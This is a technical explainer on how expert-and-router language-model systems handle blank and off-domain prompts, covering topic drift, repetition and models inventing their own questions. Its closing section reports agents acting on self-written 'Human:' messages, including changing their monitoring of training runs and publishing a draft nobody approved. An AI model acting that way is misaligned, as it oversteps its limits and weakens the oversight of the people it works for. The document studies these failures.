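# How Specialised Language-Model Experts Behave on Empty or Off-Domain Prompts

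## What are specialised experts and routers, and what counts as an empty or off-domain prompt?

Some language-model systems combine several specialised models. Each specialist, or *expert*, is a language model (or a separable part of one) that developers trained mainly on one *domain*, a body of text that shares a source or subject, such as court opinions, source code or chemistry papers. A *router* decides which experts handle a prompt and how much weight each gets. Developers like this design because they can train the experts separately, even in different organisations, and can add or remove one without retraining the rest.

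The design assumes that the prompt has a subject, but many prompts don't. People send blank messages, stray full stops, or "summarise this" with nothing attached, and sometimes a question about law reaches the chemistry expert. The system still produces text in these cases. Nobody seems to have published a large-scale test of how automatically clustered experts respond to empty prompts, so conclusions about them rest partly on measurements of general models and partly on reasoning from how experts and routers work.

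### How a language model continues text

A language model takes a sequence of *tokens* (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. Hugging Face's *Generation with LLMs*, a guide to a widely used software library, calls this loop autoregressive generation. The loop can run even if the prompt contains no question or topic.

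A language model needs a starting point to generate text, so developers reserve a special *beginning-of-text token*. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists one for the Llama 3 models. When a program passes no input, the Hugging Face library starts generation from this token. OpenAI's completion service instead uses the token that separated documents in training, so that the model, according to OpenAI's *Create completion*, generates "as if from the beginning of a new document". An empty input therefore reaches the model as a token marking the start of a document, with no indication of what the document contains.

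A *base model* has only had the first and largest stage of training, on a huge body of text, and it continues whatever document it is given. A *chat model* has had further training on conversations. It still works by continuing a sequence, because, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, a conversation is one long sequence of tokens. A *chat template* adds fixed markers that separate system, user and assistant text, and it usually ends the prompt with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. A blank message to a chat model therefore arrives wrapped in several tokens, all of which make a reply the likely continuation.

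The usual measure of how well a model predicts a text is *perplexity*; lower is better. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it, for a text of *t* predicted tokens, as

$$\text{PPL}(X)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where the probability inside the logarithm is the one the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. The figure depends on the procedure as well as the model: in Hugging Face's worked example, the same GPT-2 model scores 19.44 or 16.44 on the same text, depending on how much earlier context each prediction gets. For a zero-length prompt *t* is zero and perplexity has no value at all, which matters for any router that relies on it.

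### How developers make an expert

Most of the recent methods build on *Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022), which starts with a general *seed model* trained on mixed text. The method copies this model once per domain (branch), continues training each copy on text from its own domain (train), and puts the resulting experts into a common collection (merge). The objective throughout is to predict the next token, and only the text changes. The method also places a beginning-of-document token before every training document, so in the second step a legal expert's training data contains that token only before legal documents.

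Merging can mean several things. An *ensemble* runs the chosen experts side by side and takes a weighted average of their next-token probabilities. Developers can also average the experts' parameters into a single model of ordinary size. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, attribute the success of this averaging mainly to the shared seed model, since copies of one model tend to stay close enough for their average to work. After this averaging, no separate experts remain for a router to choose from.

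Kumaresan (2026), in *KALAVAI*, compared two ways of combining three specialists of 410 million parameters each. Plain parameter averaging gave a prediction loss 3.4% worse than the best single specialist's. Keeping the specialists separate and training a router over them gave a loss 7.7% better, but every specialist had to run on every input. Across six test conditions, the router's gain grew with the distance the specialists had moved from the seed model and fell to about zero when they had barely moved, though six conditions are few for a general law. The same specialists also became worse at text outside their domains, so the divergence that makes combining them worthwhile also makes predictions worse when a prompt reaches the wrong specialist.

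### From DEMix to the modular systems of 2026

This line of work began with DEMix, short for "domain expert mixture", a year before Branch-Train-Merge. A *transformer*, the standard type of language model, alternates attention layers, which pass information between tokens, with feedforward layers, which process each token separately. Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *DEMIX Layers*, replaced every feedforward layer with eight parallel experts, one for each source of text, and during training sent all of a document's tokens to the expert for its source. With the experts mixed at test time, this cut average perplexity on the training domains from 20.6 to 17.8 in their smallest models. At 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity fell only from 13.8 to 13.4, and an ordinary model with a domain label in front of its input did equally well. Branch-Train-Merge then gave each domain its own model,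 with no shared parameters. On eight domains absent from the experts' training, its largest ensemble reached a perplexity of 16.3, against 18.4 for a single model trained with the same computing budget. Ensembles of models trained on random slices of the data did poorly, which suggests that specialisation mattered, not just the number of models.

Both methods required knowing where each document came from. Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*, removed that requirement. They turned each document into a list of numbers that reflects its distinctive words, grouped documents with similar numbers into *clusters* of equal size, and trained one expert per cluster, with up to 128 clusters. One of their two corpora held academic papers from 20 fields of study. Domains found this way have no names unless someone inspects the clusters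 and names them.

Later systems also trained experts separately but combined them differently. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, trained each expert alongside a frozen public model, using seven datasets that stood in for private collections. The public model also serves as a *fallback*, the general model that takes over when no expert fits. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, applied the approach to chat models, with experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. Their combined system averaged 49.1 over seven groups of benchmarks, close to the 50.5 from retraining one model on everything. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes a pool of 61 models contributed by researchers elsewhere. One of its routers is a language model that picks from the pool using written descriptions.

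### Whole-model experts and token-level experts

The word "expert" can also mean one of the feedforward networks in a *mixture-of-experts* layer. Many large models contain these layers, and in each one a small router selects a few of the networks for each token. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a model with 128 such networks per layer, eight of which process each token. Nobody assigns these small experts a subject, and they develop whatever division of labour helps the whole model predict text.

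That division seldom follows subjects. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) took the 20 internal features that best predicted when each small expert would be active and grouped them by meaning. If an expert covered one coherent domain, its features should have fallen into one group. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b they fell into 11.3 groups on average, not very far below the 16.6 expected by chance. Wang and colleagues likewise describe the experts in standard models as specialising in things like prepositions and punctuation. When they kept only the quarter of experts most relevant to a subject, a standard model lost about 10 percentage points on tests of that subject, while EMO, which was trained to make all the tokens of a document draw on a shared pool of experts, lost about 1.

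Subject matter has some effect even in standard mixture-of-experts models. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that the same types of token select partly different neurons inside the experts depending on the domain of the surrounding text. When such a model receives a blank message, the beginning-of-text token passes through a handful of small networks at each layer and the next token through a different handful, but the model has no "chemistry expert" to which the message could go.

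The text an expert was trained on therefore doesn't determine how often the router chooses. FlexOlmo's experts are each trained on one domain, yet its router chooses among them token by token. *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026) describes a router that switches between entire models at every token. The training text matters more for empty and off-domain prompts, because an expert can drift towards a subject only if its training focused on one. Unless otherwise specified, "expert" below means one trained on a domain or cluster.

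### Kinds of input

The inputs that cause trouble differ in what they leave out.

| Input | Example sent to a chemistry expert | What reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-length | A blank message | The beginning-of-text token, perhaps with template markers |
| Whitespace or punctuation | Three spaces, or "." | A few tokens that carry no content |
| Topic-neutral | "Actually," | Words that name no subject |
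| Content missing | "Summarise this", with no text | A task without its material |
| Off-domain | "Can my landlord keep my deposit?" | A clear subject outside chemistry |

The top two rows are both *empty prompts*, though a program that only checks for zero length will catch the first and miss the second. The term *topic-neutral* comes from Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, who wrote 36 short prompts without names or subject-specific words. Their set includes punctuation-only prompts, but keeping those separate is more useful here because words can hint at a kind of text without naming a topic. Their prompt "This article presents," makes an article far more likely than a poem, while a full stop gives no such hint.

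In a prompt with missing content, the user's intention is clear but the material is absent, perhaps because an attachment failed to load. A model can recognise the task but has nothing to work on.

A prompt is off-domain only relative to a particular expert, so the landlord question would be ordinary for a legal expert in the same system. Some prompts lie outside every expert's domain. Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues tested DEMix on eight further sources, including tweets and GitHub code, that matched none of its eight experts exactly. They also acknowledge that researchers still disagree about what a domain is. The boundary is even less clear when domains are clusters, because a cluster has a centre but no edge. A prompt about the history of the periodic table may sit between chemistry and history, so whether it is off-domain is a matter of degree.

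### Kinds of output

A system may *abstain* on one of these inputs, which means either refusing to answer or asking what the user wants. When Kwon and Zou put the prompt "Let's think step by step" inside a chat template, models often replied with a short question about what to think through. A system may also give a relevant answer to an off-domain prompt if the expert has kept enough of the seed model's general knowledge.

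The remaining outcomes are harder to excuse in an assistant. *Topic drift* is output on a subject the prompt did not raise. An *invented question* is a question or task that the model writes itself and then treats as the user's. *Repetition* is output that loops, which Kwon and Zou count as occurring when a phrase of at least ten characters occurs at least five times in a row and fills at least 5% of the output. One response can show all of these, such as an invented exam question about acids followed by an answer that ends in the same line over and over.

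Whether an outcome is a failure depends on what the model is for. Base models are built to continue text, so it is not a failure when one continues "Actually," with a short story. A chat assistant that answers a blank message with a page on reaction rates has failed, even if everything on the page is true.

### A chemistry expert receives an empty message

Suppose a developer has trained an expert on a cluster of chemistry papers from a corpus of academic papers, and a user sends an empty prompt.

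If the expert is a base model with no chat template, the software handles an empty prompt by inserting a beginning-of-text token. The router must then choose an expert with almost no information, and it might choose the chemistry expert. In that expert's latest round of training, the token appeared only before the opening words of chemistry papers, so the expert should assign high probabilities to words that open such papers. The software might draw "Synthesis", then "of", then the name of a compound, and every later prediction depends on those words. Generation continues until the expert produces an end-of-text token or the output reaches its length limit, and the user gets the start of a chemistry paper they didn't request. The training method would lead one to expect this kind of topic drift, but how often it happens needs to be measured.

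A chat template turns the same blank message into a marker that opens the user's turn, one that closes it, and one that opens the assistant's turn. The expert will then probably write a reply, and the reply's content depends on the conversations in the expert's training data. If those were all chemistry questions and answers, the expert may well produce a chemistry answer, perhaps after supplying the question itself. A broader mix of conversations should make "What would you like help with?" more likely. Morrison and colleagues did mix general instruction data into their experts' training, but to stop the experts from forgetting other skills, not to prepare them for blank messages.

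## What do language models write when the prompt gives no topic?

When a prompt names no topic, most of what general language models write is coherent. Researchers have counted more than a hundred subjects in this output, and the most common ones differ between model families.

### Sampling without a prompt

The simplest way to find out what a model writes by default is to give it only the beginning-of-text token, let it write, and repeat this thousands of times. This method is *unconditional sampling*. It works because a language model assigns a probability to every possible document, namely the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

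$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid \text{start},x_{<i})$$

If the software draws each token strictly according to the model's probabilities, it also produces whole documents in proportion to their probability. A model that puts a tenth of its probability on recipes will write a recipe about one time in ten.

Software often doesn't sample directly from the model's probabilities. A *temperature* below 1 makes likely tokens even likelier, and a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the *k* most likely tokens at each step, and *top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Discarding unlikely tokens helps keep the text coherent, but it probably also makes the model's most common outputs even more common.

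An early use of the method was a privacy attack on GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. The attack in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) drew samples of 256 tokens from a one-token prompt, choosing among the 40 most likely tokens at each step. The researchers hoped that high-probability text would include passages the model had memorised from its training data.

A more recent use is to stop models from forgetting. Bansal and Sanghavi (2025), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, wanted to fine-tune a model (train it further on new data) without moving it too far from the original. They measured the distance with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate:

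$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_{\text{new}})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{old}}}\left[\log p_{\text{old}}(x)-\log p_{\text{new}}(x)\right]$$

The average is over documents drawn from the old model, so estimating it requires unconditional samples, which can be approximated by sampling from the start token alone. Bansal and Sanghavi give an example from each of two models. OLMo-1B, a small base model, began a passage on how the coronavirus pandemic had changed people's lives. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, began with a remark about a publisher's imprint in a book and soon wrote "Wait, let me", which is how such models typically interrupt their own reasoning. Its unprompted samples often contain "Wait", so the effects of a late stage of training can appear even in text generated without a prompt.

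### Kwon and Zou's experiment

The most detailed evidence comes from Kwon and Zou, who collected 256,000 samples from 16 models. Instead of a bare start token they used their 36 topic-neutral prompts, six in each of six styles:

| Style | Example |
|---|---|
| Conversational opening | "You know," |
| Step-by-step reasoning | "Let's break this down." |
| Statement of intent | "I want to learn about something." |
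| Question | "Shall we explore something?" |
| Research writing | "This study analyzes" |
| Punctuation only | "?" |

Only the punctuation prompts, a sixth of the set, are empty in the sense defined earlier.

Kwon and Zou tested two GPT-OSS models from OpenAI, two DeepSeek models, five Llama models from Meta and seven Qwen models from Alibaba. The models ranged from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. All had downloadable weights, which Kwon and Zou required so that no provider's hidden system prompt could influence the text. For each sample, their program picked one of the 36 prompts at random and passed it to the model without a chat template. The model then wrote up to 4,096 tokens at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9.

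Kwon and Zou had too much text to sort by hand, so they used GPT-OSS-120B, itself one of the 16 models, to give each output a broad category such as mathematics and a narrower one such as topology. Before labelling, they cut off each repetitive output at the point where the repetition began. They then dropped the 3.8% of samples that GPT-OSS-120B had labelled as unknown or failed.

### Topics and difficulty

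The output ranged from law and finance to cooking, archaeology and fashion. Kwon and Zou found 123 categories with at least 50 samples each, which together covered 98.6% of the data. Mathematics and programming were among the top five categories in every model family, but in very different amounts. Programming made up 27.1% of GPT-OSS's output and mathematics made up 24.6%.

| Family | Mathematics and programming together | Other notable output | Programming samples rated advanced or expert |
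|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 51.7% | Almost no religion (under 0.05%) | 68.2% |
| Qwen | 22.7% | Many multiple-choice exam questions | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek | 19.9% | Religion (4.6%) | 56.4% |
| Llama | Lowest of the four | Literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%), philosophy (6.7%) | 27.6% |

Some of these preferences are small in absolute terms. DeepSeek wrote about religion more than any other family did, but in fewer than 5% of its samples. Llama's most common liberal-arts subject was literature, at less than a tenth of its output. Only GPT-OSS came close to concentrating on one subject as a specialised expert would.

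The families also differed within a subject. In programming, GPT-OSS mostly produced algorithm problems, Llama and Qwen produced general Python, and DeepSeek tended towards Fortran, an old language for scientific computing. In mathematics, GPT-OSS tended towards number theory and the other three towards algebra, often little more than arithmetic or simple polynomials.

To compare difficulty, Kwon and Zou had Claude 4.5 Opus grade 31,732 mathematics and programming samples as basic, intermediate, advanced or expert. Claude rated GPT-OSS's samples as much harder than those of the other model families, as the table shows for programming. Some of that difference comes from the grading instructions, which place competition and job-interview problems in the expert tier regardless of their actual depth. GPT-OSS writes many such problems. When Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the samples, the gaps between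 families shrank, but GPT-OSS's samples were still mostly at the upper levels.

### How much depends on the labels and the prompts

GPT-OSS-120B's labels could be biased when it labels text from its own model family, so Kwon and Zou had Claude and Gemini relabel 32,768 samples. GPT-OSS-120B's broad category matched Claude's for 75% of the samples and Gemini's for 72%, and all three matched for 63%. Many disagreements were between related categories, such as medicine and biology or computer science and mathematics, where a text can reasonably belong to both.

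All three labelling models put more than half of GPT-OSS's output in mathematics and programming, so the main finding doesn't depend on which model assigned the labels. Kwon and Zou checked only about 200 labels by hand and judged them reliable enough, without calculating an error rate. That is enough to trust the large gaps between model families, but differences of a percentage point or two are less reliable.

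The choice of prompts mattered in one way and not in another. Kwon and Zou split the prompts at random into two halves, with three prompts of each style in each half, and compared the topics that each half produced. Their measure was the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a symmetrical relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It compares two distributions *P* and *Q* with their average *M*:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

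With base-2 logarithms, the measure runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Over ten random splits, the two halves differed by 0.064 on average across the four families, so swapping one prompt for another of the same style changed little.

The style of the opening affected the topic more. Research-style openings often led to medicine and biology, presumably because so many papers that begin "This study analyzes" are biomedical. Conversational openings, step-by-step openings and bare punctuation all led mainly to mathematics and programming. The punctuation result is the most relevant to empty prompts. The shares in the table above average over all six styles, so a set with more research openings would have produced more medicine.

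Kwon and Zou used the same measure to compare individual models, subtracting the divergence from 1 to get a similarity score. The two GPT-OSS models scored 0.94, although one is six times the size of the other. Two versions of Qwen3-235B, one trained to reason before answering and one not, scored 0.93. Models within a family were generally this close, except in the DeepSeek family. A similarity of 0.94 corresponds to a divergence of 0.06, about what Kwon and Zou got by swapping half the prompts for the other half. The comparison is loose, because the prompt test pooled whole families, but it suggests that differences this small are weak evidence that two models really differ.

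A single output still contains much information about its source. Kwon and Zou trained a simple classifier on numerical representations of the texts, and it identified the correct family for 80.4% of outputs not used in training. It identified the exact model for 49.6%, compared with about 6% for random guessing among the 16 models.

### Repetition

The models fell into repetition, as defined earlier, in 6.8% of all samples. More than 96% of these loops continued until the model reached its token limit. DeepSeek looped in 1.9% of its samples and Qwen in 10.3%.

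The loops began late, on average after about 3,000 characters in DeepSeek's output, 6,300 in Qwen's and 6,900 in GPT-OSS's. An assistant that stops after a paragraph or two would therefore rarely reach that point, and the 6.8% partly reflects the high limit of 4,096 tokens.

The models also differed in what they repeated. GPT-OSS's loops averaged 42 characters and often consisted of formatting, such as the marks that open and close a block of code. Qwen's averaged 250 characters. Four stock polite phrases, including "feel free to" and "let me know", appeared in about 27% of the looping samples from both GPT-OSS and Qwen, but in only 0.6% of DeepSeek's. One DeepSeek loop was formatted like a stored chat log, with a mathematics question from a "human" and a solution from "gpt". Kwon and Zou could not tell whether the model had memorised this exchange or made it up. Some loops contained links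 to social media accounts. Most of the links were dead, but one Llama sample included Facebook and Instagram addresses that worked in January 2026.

Together AI's *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026), a summary from the company where Kwon and Zou work, describes the method as a glimpse of what a model has learned "before alignment and prompting take over". The method removes most of the prompting but not the alignment, because all 16 models had already been through chat or reasoning training. Leaving out the template removes only the markers that normally accompany that training, which is also where courtesies such as "Let me know if you need anything else" come from. The results therefore describe chat models working outside their usual format, and base models might have produced a different mix of subjects.

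### Why unprompted topics are a poor guide to ability

Kwon and Zou warn against reading the topic shares as a list of what each family does well. GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of its samples, the lowest rate of the four families, but they point out that it isn't necessarily worse than the others on tests of legal reasoning. They ran no such tests, so the example is only suggestive.

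Unprompted samples estimate how likely a model is to start writing about a subject, *p*(subject). A test measures how likely the model is to answer correctly when asked a question, *p*(correct answer | question). Training can change either probability without changing the other much. For example, a model that almost never opens with a contract clause may still analyse one well when a user pastes it in.

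According to Together AI, the researchers considered all the models broadly competitive in mathematics and programming and so expected them to write about these subjects at similar rates. The actual shares ranged from under a fifth to over half.

The topics a specialised expert writes about on empty prompts don't reliably indicate its knowledge. A legal expert may write about law every time without having much legal knowledge, and a chemistry expert that never mentions history unprompted may still have most of its seed model's knowledge of history.

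### The same prompts inside a chat template

When the same prompts were placed in a chat template, which is how people normally use these models, the models often replied with a question about what the user wanted. Kwon and Zou attribute this to post-training, the later stages in which developers train a model to identify and serve a user's intention. They don't report how often it happened, or whether it was as common with a full stop as with "Let's think step by step", which at least contains a request. A template also doesn't guarantee a sensible reply, because a model given only the opening of a user's turn may write the user's question itself.

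Their appendix does contain a controlled comparison of answers with and without the template, but for a prompt that names a subject. They asked 14 models to "Write a metaphor about time", 50 times each with the template and 50 times without. With the template, the answers mostly compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, they also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow. The template thus narrowed the range of answers, but the experiment doesn't test whether it reliably stops a model from drifting when the prompt names no subject.

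The topic shares above therefore don't predict what a chat assistant will do with a blank message. They are more relevant to experts that run as base models and to systems whose software omits or garbles the template.

### What is known about specialised models

Nobody appears to have counted the subjects of cluster-trained experts' output in this way. The model cards of modular releases may contain a few examples of unprompted output, but too few to establish a rate. There is some evidence on other kinds of specialised model.

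*Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a direct test. Yang and colleagues gave only a start token to CodeParrot, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on about 5 million Python files, and generated 20,000 outputs of up to 512 tokens. The outputs contained 40,125 distinct passages of at least six lines that exactly matched the training files. The researchers sorted 381 of these passages by hand and found licence or copyright text in 216 and import statements, which load other code, in 129. Both usually appear at the top of a file.

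When prompted with the most frequently copied passages, mainly licences, the model wrote more of what comes later in a file. In a new sample of 381 copied passages, licence text fell to 150 and import statements rose to 211. This fits the expectation that a specialised model with an empty prompt will write the opening of a typical training document. However, the counts cover only copied passages, and a model trained only on Python files has little else to write. An expert copied from a general seed model could write other kinds of text, and results from CodeParrot can't show how often it would.

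Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, came closer to the way developers make experts by further training three general models on abstracts of biomedical papers. They then measured the probability each model gave to real abstracts and to rewritten versions with the same structure but a non-medical topic. The training shifted probability towards biomedical text, most strongly in the first ten or so tokens of a document. Zhang and Wu infer that such a model would be much more likely to write about its training topic when given no prompt. The inference is reasonable, since a model given an empty prompt has to generate those first tokens itself, but it is based on probabilities for existing texts, not on the topics of text the models generated.

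Fine-tuning on a narrow subject also leaves traces inside the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models' internal activity on the first few tokens of random text before and after fine-tuning. Adding the difference to the model's activity during generation produced text similar to the fine-tuning data in format and general content. Because this intervention amplifies the trace, it can't show how often the subject would appear without it.

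The mix of training data should matter too. *Diff Mining* (2026), which looks for similar traces in models' next-token scores, reports that adding general pretraining text to the fine-tuning data weakens these traces and can make the subject harder to detect. An expert trained only on its cluster would then be more prone to drift than one also trained on general text.

Two existing collections of samples could help fill this gap with little work. OpenAI released text from a GPT-2 model that it had fine-tuned to write Amazon reviews, for research on detecting machine-written text. If those samples were drawn without prompts, counting the reviews would show how often one narrow model writes in its specialty when given no topic. Kwon and Zou's 16 models include Qwen3-Coder, a programming specialist, but their topic shares combine it with the rest of the Qwen family. They have published all 256,000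 samples, so anyone could check whether Qwen3-Coder writes code more often than the general-purpose Qwen models do.

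## Why do models invent a question and then answer it?

A chat model can write the user's side of a conversation as well as the assistant's, because its training text contains both. Which side it writes next depends mostly on the last markers in the input. If the input ends where a user's message should begin, the model will probably write one, usually a question or request. Once that message is in the sequence, the model will probably write an answer.

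### An input that stops before the user's message

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *MAGPIE*, used this behaviour to produce training data. The template for Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct arranges a conversation with one question in this order:

1. a marker for the beginning of the text
2. the user header: an opening marker, the word "user" and a closing marker
3. the user's message
4. an end-of-turn marker
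5. the assistant header, built the same way around the word "assistant"
6. the model's reply and another end-of-turn marker

Magpie's input ends with the user header. In the model's training conversations, a request followed that header, so the model writes one, such as "How do you handle stress and overwhelm?", and then an end marker. Magpie then inserts the request into a complete template and runs the same model again, which answers it as it would answer a person.

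Xu and colleagues generated 3 million requests with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 1 million with the 70-billion-parameter version. The 3 million requests took about an hour and a half to generate on four graphics processors, and the answers took 50 hours. More than half of the larger model's requests asked for information. Creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics were the next most common categories.

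Xu and colleagues used only 300,000 conversations at a time for their main training tests. To build one of these sets, they took the larger model's output and removed repeated requests, poor requests and answers that a scoring model had rated badly, then kept the conversations with the longest answers. They trained the base version of Llama-3-8B on this set and compared it with Meta's chat version, which was trained on more than 10 million examples.

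| Test | Trained on 300,000 Magpie conversations | Meta's chat version |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (wins against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length) | 25.1% | 22.9% |
| Arena-Hard (wins against GPT-4 on harder requests) | 18.9% | 20.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 47.9% | 71.7% |

Xu and colleagues attribute the weak performance in mathematics to the small share of reasoning problems among the requests. Adding 150,000 generated problems in mathematics, code and reasoning raised the GSM8K score to 63.1%.

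Later projects have built on Magpie or tried to improve on it. *PIKA* (2025) describes a synthetic dataset whose prompts average 7.39 on a ten-point difficulty scale, well above Magpie's. *Instruction Mining From Images* (2026) applies the method to models that accept pictures. The model receives a system prompt and an image but no question, writes a question about the image, and answers it. The image supplies the subject, which would have to come from the model's training if it worked with text alone and no system prompt.

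### Why the question comes first

The probability of an invented question *Q* followed by an answer *A* has two factors, where *s* is whatever the software supplied at the start:

$$p(Q,A\mid s)=p(Q\mid s)\;p(A\mid Q,s)$$

A model answers a question it has invented just as it would answer a user's, because a question has the same effect on the next token whoever wrote it, as long as the surrounding markers are the same. In question-and-answer text, the question nearly always comes before the answer, so a model trained to predict all of that text learns to open with questions. But developers often *mask* the question during chat training, scoring the model only on its predictions of the answer. Xu and colleagues found that Magpie works on models trained this way too. They guessed that these models had implicitly memorised the questions, but they did not settle the matter.

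In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied this question using OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They suspected that a model associates template markers with post-training data because the markers appear only there. To test this, they generated 1,000 texts from the start token alone and 1,000 from the start token plus the user marker. They converted each text to a numerical representation and used it to find the most similar of the 939,000 examples in the model's first stage of chat training. Out of a maximum of 1, the average similarity was 0.857 with the start token alone and 0.892 with the user marker added.

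The difference supports their explanation, but it is small. They give no score for unrelated text, so readers can't judge how close 0.857 already is. OLMo 2's template also begins with the same start token, so even the bare token came before questions in training.

Some of the "invented" questions were memorised from training data. In one sample, OLMo 2 wrote a multiple-choice problem asking for the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432, chose the correct option, 5184, and added an explanation. The training data contained the same problem with the same answer, but its four wrong options were different. The two versions had a similarity of only 0.70 when compared by their characters, but 0.99 when compared by their numerical representations. Barbero and colleagues estimate that character matching misses at least nine-tenths of such cases, although they set their own threshold for a match, 0.95, by reading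 examples and using their judgement.

They also offer a mathematical explanation of how training on answers alone could make questions likelier. Each training step moves the model's parameters a small distance, η, in the direction that most increases the probability of the answer. To a first approximation, the same step changes the probability of the question by

$$\Delta\log P(Q)\approx\eta\,\big(\nabla\log P(A\mid Q)\big)^{\top}\,\nabla\log P(Q)$$

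The two gradients (∇) are the directions that most quickly raise the probability of the answer and of the question. If they point partly the same way, their product is positive and the question becomes more probable too. For example, a step that makes chemical terms more probable in answers may well make them more probable in questions.

Barbero and colleagues call this speculation and didn't measure the gradients. They did find a similar effect in Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards correct answers and never directly rewards predicting the question. The probability of many training questions still rose, in some cases from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

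*Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) provides further evidence that training a model on replies also affects the user messages it writes. In the study, models wrote the user's next message after an answer. A small Qwen model was trained further on about 5,000 examples from longer conversations, with the sole aim of improving the assistant's replies. The share of its user messages that reacted sensibly to the answer then rose from 1% to 48% on one benchmark.

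### Open turn, empty turn and no template

An invented question can follow from three different inputs, which may all look like "nothing" to the person at the keyboard.

| Input | What the model has to write | Likely output | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User header, turn left open | The user's message | A question, sometimes with its answer | Measured on general chat models |
| User header, turn closed at once, assistant header | A reply to an empty message | An offer of help, or an answer to an unstated question | Mostly reasoning |
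| No template | The start of a document | Any kind of text, including an exam or a forum thread | Measured on general chat models |

Magpie uses the open turn. In practice, an open turn probably comes from faulty software, such as a program that builds the template itself and omits the end. The model may write only the question and stop at its end marker, so the person would see a question instead of a reply. It may also go on to write the answer without an assistant header, as OLMo 2 did with its arithmetic problem.

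Chat software normally sends a closed turn when someone submits a blank message. This is the most common of the three cases in ordinary use, but Xu and colleagues did not test it, and there seems to be no large count of such replies. The closest evidence comes from Kwon and Zou, who observed that models inside a template often ask what the user wants. The reply probably depends on the conversations the model was trained on, as with the chemistry expert described earlier. Many written solutions begin by restating the problem, so a model that answers a question nobody asked could also write out the question it invented.

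Without a chat template, the model doesn't have to write as either the user or the assistant. It may begin a document that contains both questions and answers, such as an exam paper with an answer key or a forum thread with replies, and then continue it by answering the question it wrote. Qwen's frequent multiple-choice questions in Kwon and Zou's samples fit this pattern.

### When a reply does not stop

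The end-of-turn marker is also a stop signal. When the model produces it, the software ends generation and waits for the user. If the software checks for the wrong marker, or the model fails to produce the right one, generation continues. In training conversations, another user message usually follows a reply.

Xu and colleagues added a user header after the first answer to obtain longer conversations. The model, especially the 8-billion-parameter version, sometimes failed to write as the user, so they added a system prompt describing a conversation with several rounds. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) presents UserLM-8B, a model trained specifically to write user messages. In their simulations, its developers still had to block certain opening words and discard messages longer than 25 words, which tended to reveal the whole problem at once.

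Shekkizhar and colleagues measured what ordinary chat models write when a user header follows an answer. They tested 11 models on mathematics, science and instruction-following tasks. In most tests, the software chose the most likely token at every step. Another language model sorted the results, and its labels agreed reasonably well with those of human judges.

| Type of user message | Qwen3.5 | GPT-OSS | GLM-4.7 |
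|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the original prompt | 78.5% | 11.9% | 20.2% |
| Repeats the assistant's answer | 0.0% | 70.2% | 23.0% |
| Plans a reply, as an assistant would | 0.4% | 6.8% | 43.0% |
| Plausible follow-up | 2.1% | 4.2% | 1.9% |
| New task | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.9% |

A missed stop signal is therefore more likely to produce a repeated question than a new one, at least with this way of choosing tokens. Qwen3.5 might answer the same problem again and again. With more random sampling, at a temperature of 1, Qwen3.5-27B wrote a sensible follow-up to 22% of the school mathematics answers, up from none. All these follow-ups came after a real question and answer, so the figures don't show what a model would write after an empty first turn.

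### Reports from users

Users have described similar behaviour in commercial products. Their reports show what it looks like but can't establish how often it happens or why.

Several reports concern Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Young describes how Claude Code, while monitoring training runs, wrote itself a message that began with "Human:" and then changed its monitoring as the message requested. Dwyer (2026), in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, asked for the five worst errors in a draft article. Claude Code listed five typos, wrote that they were all intentional and that the draft should go live, and published it. On the forum of Cursor, a code editor, *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript and treat it* (2026) describes an agent that offered several options and then acted on a message with option B as the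 choice, which the user had not sent.

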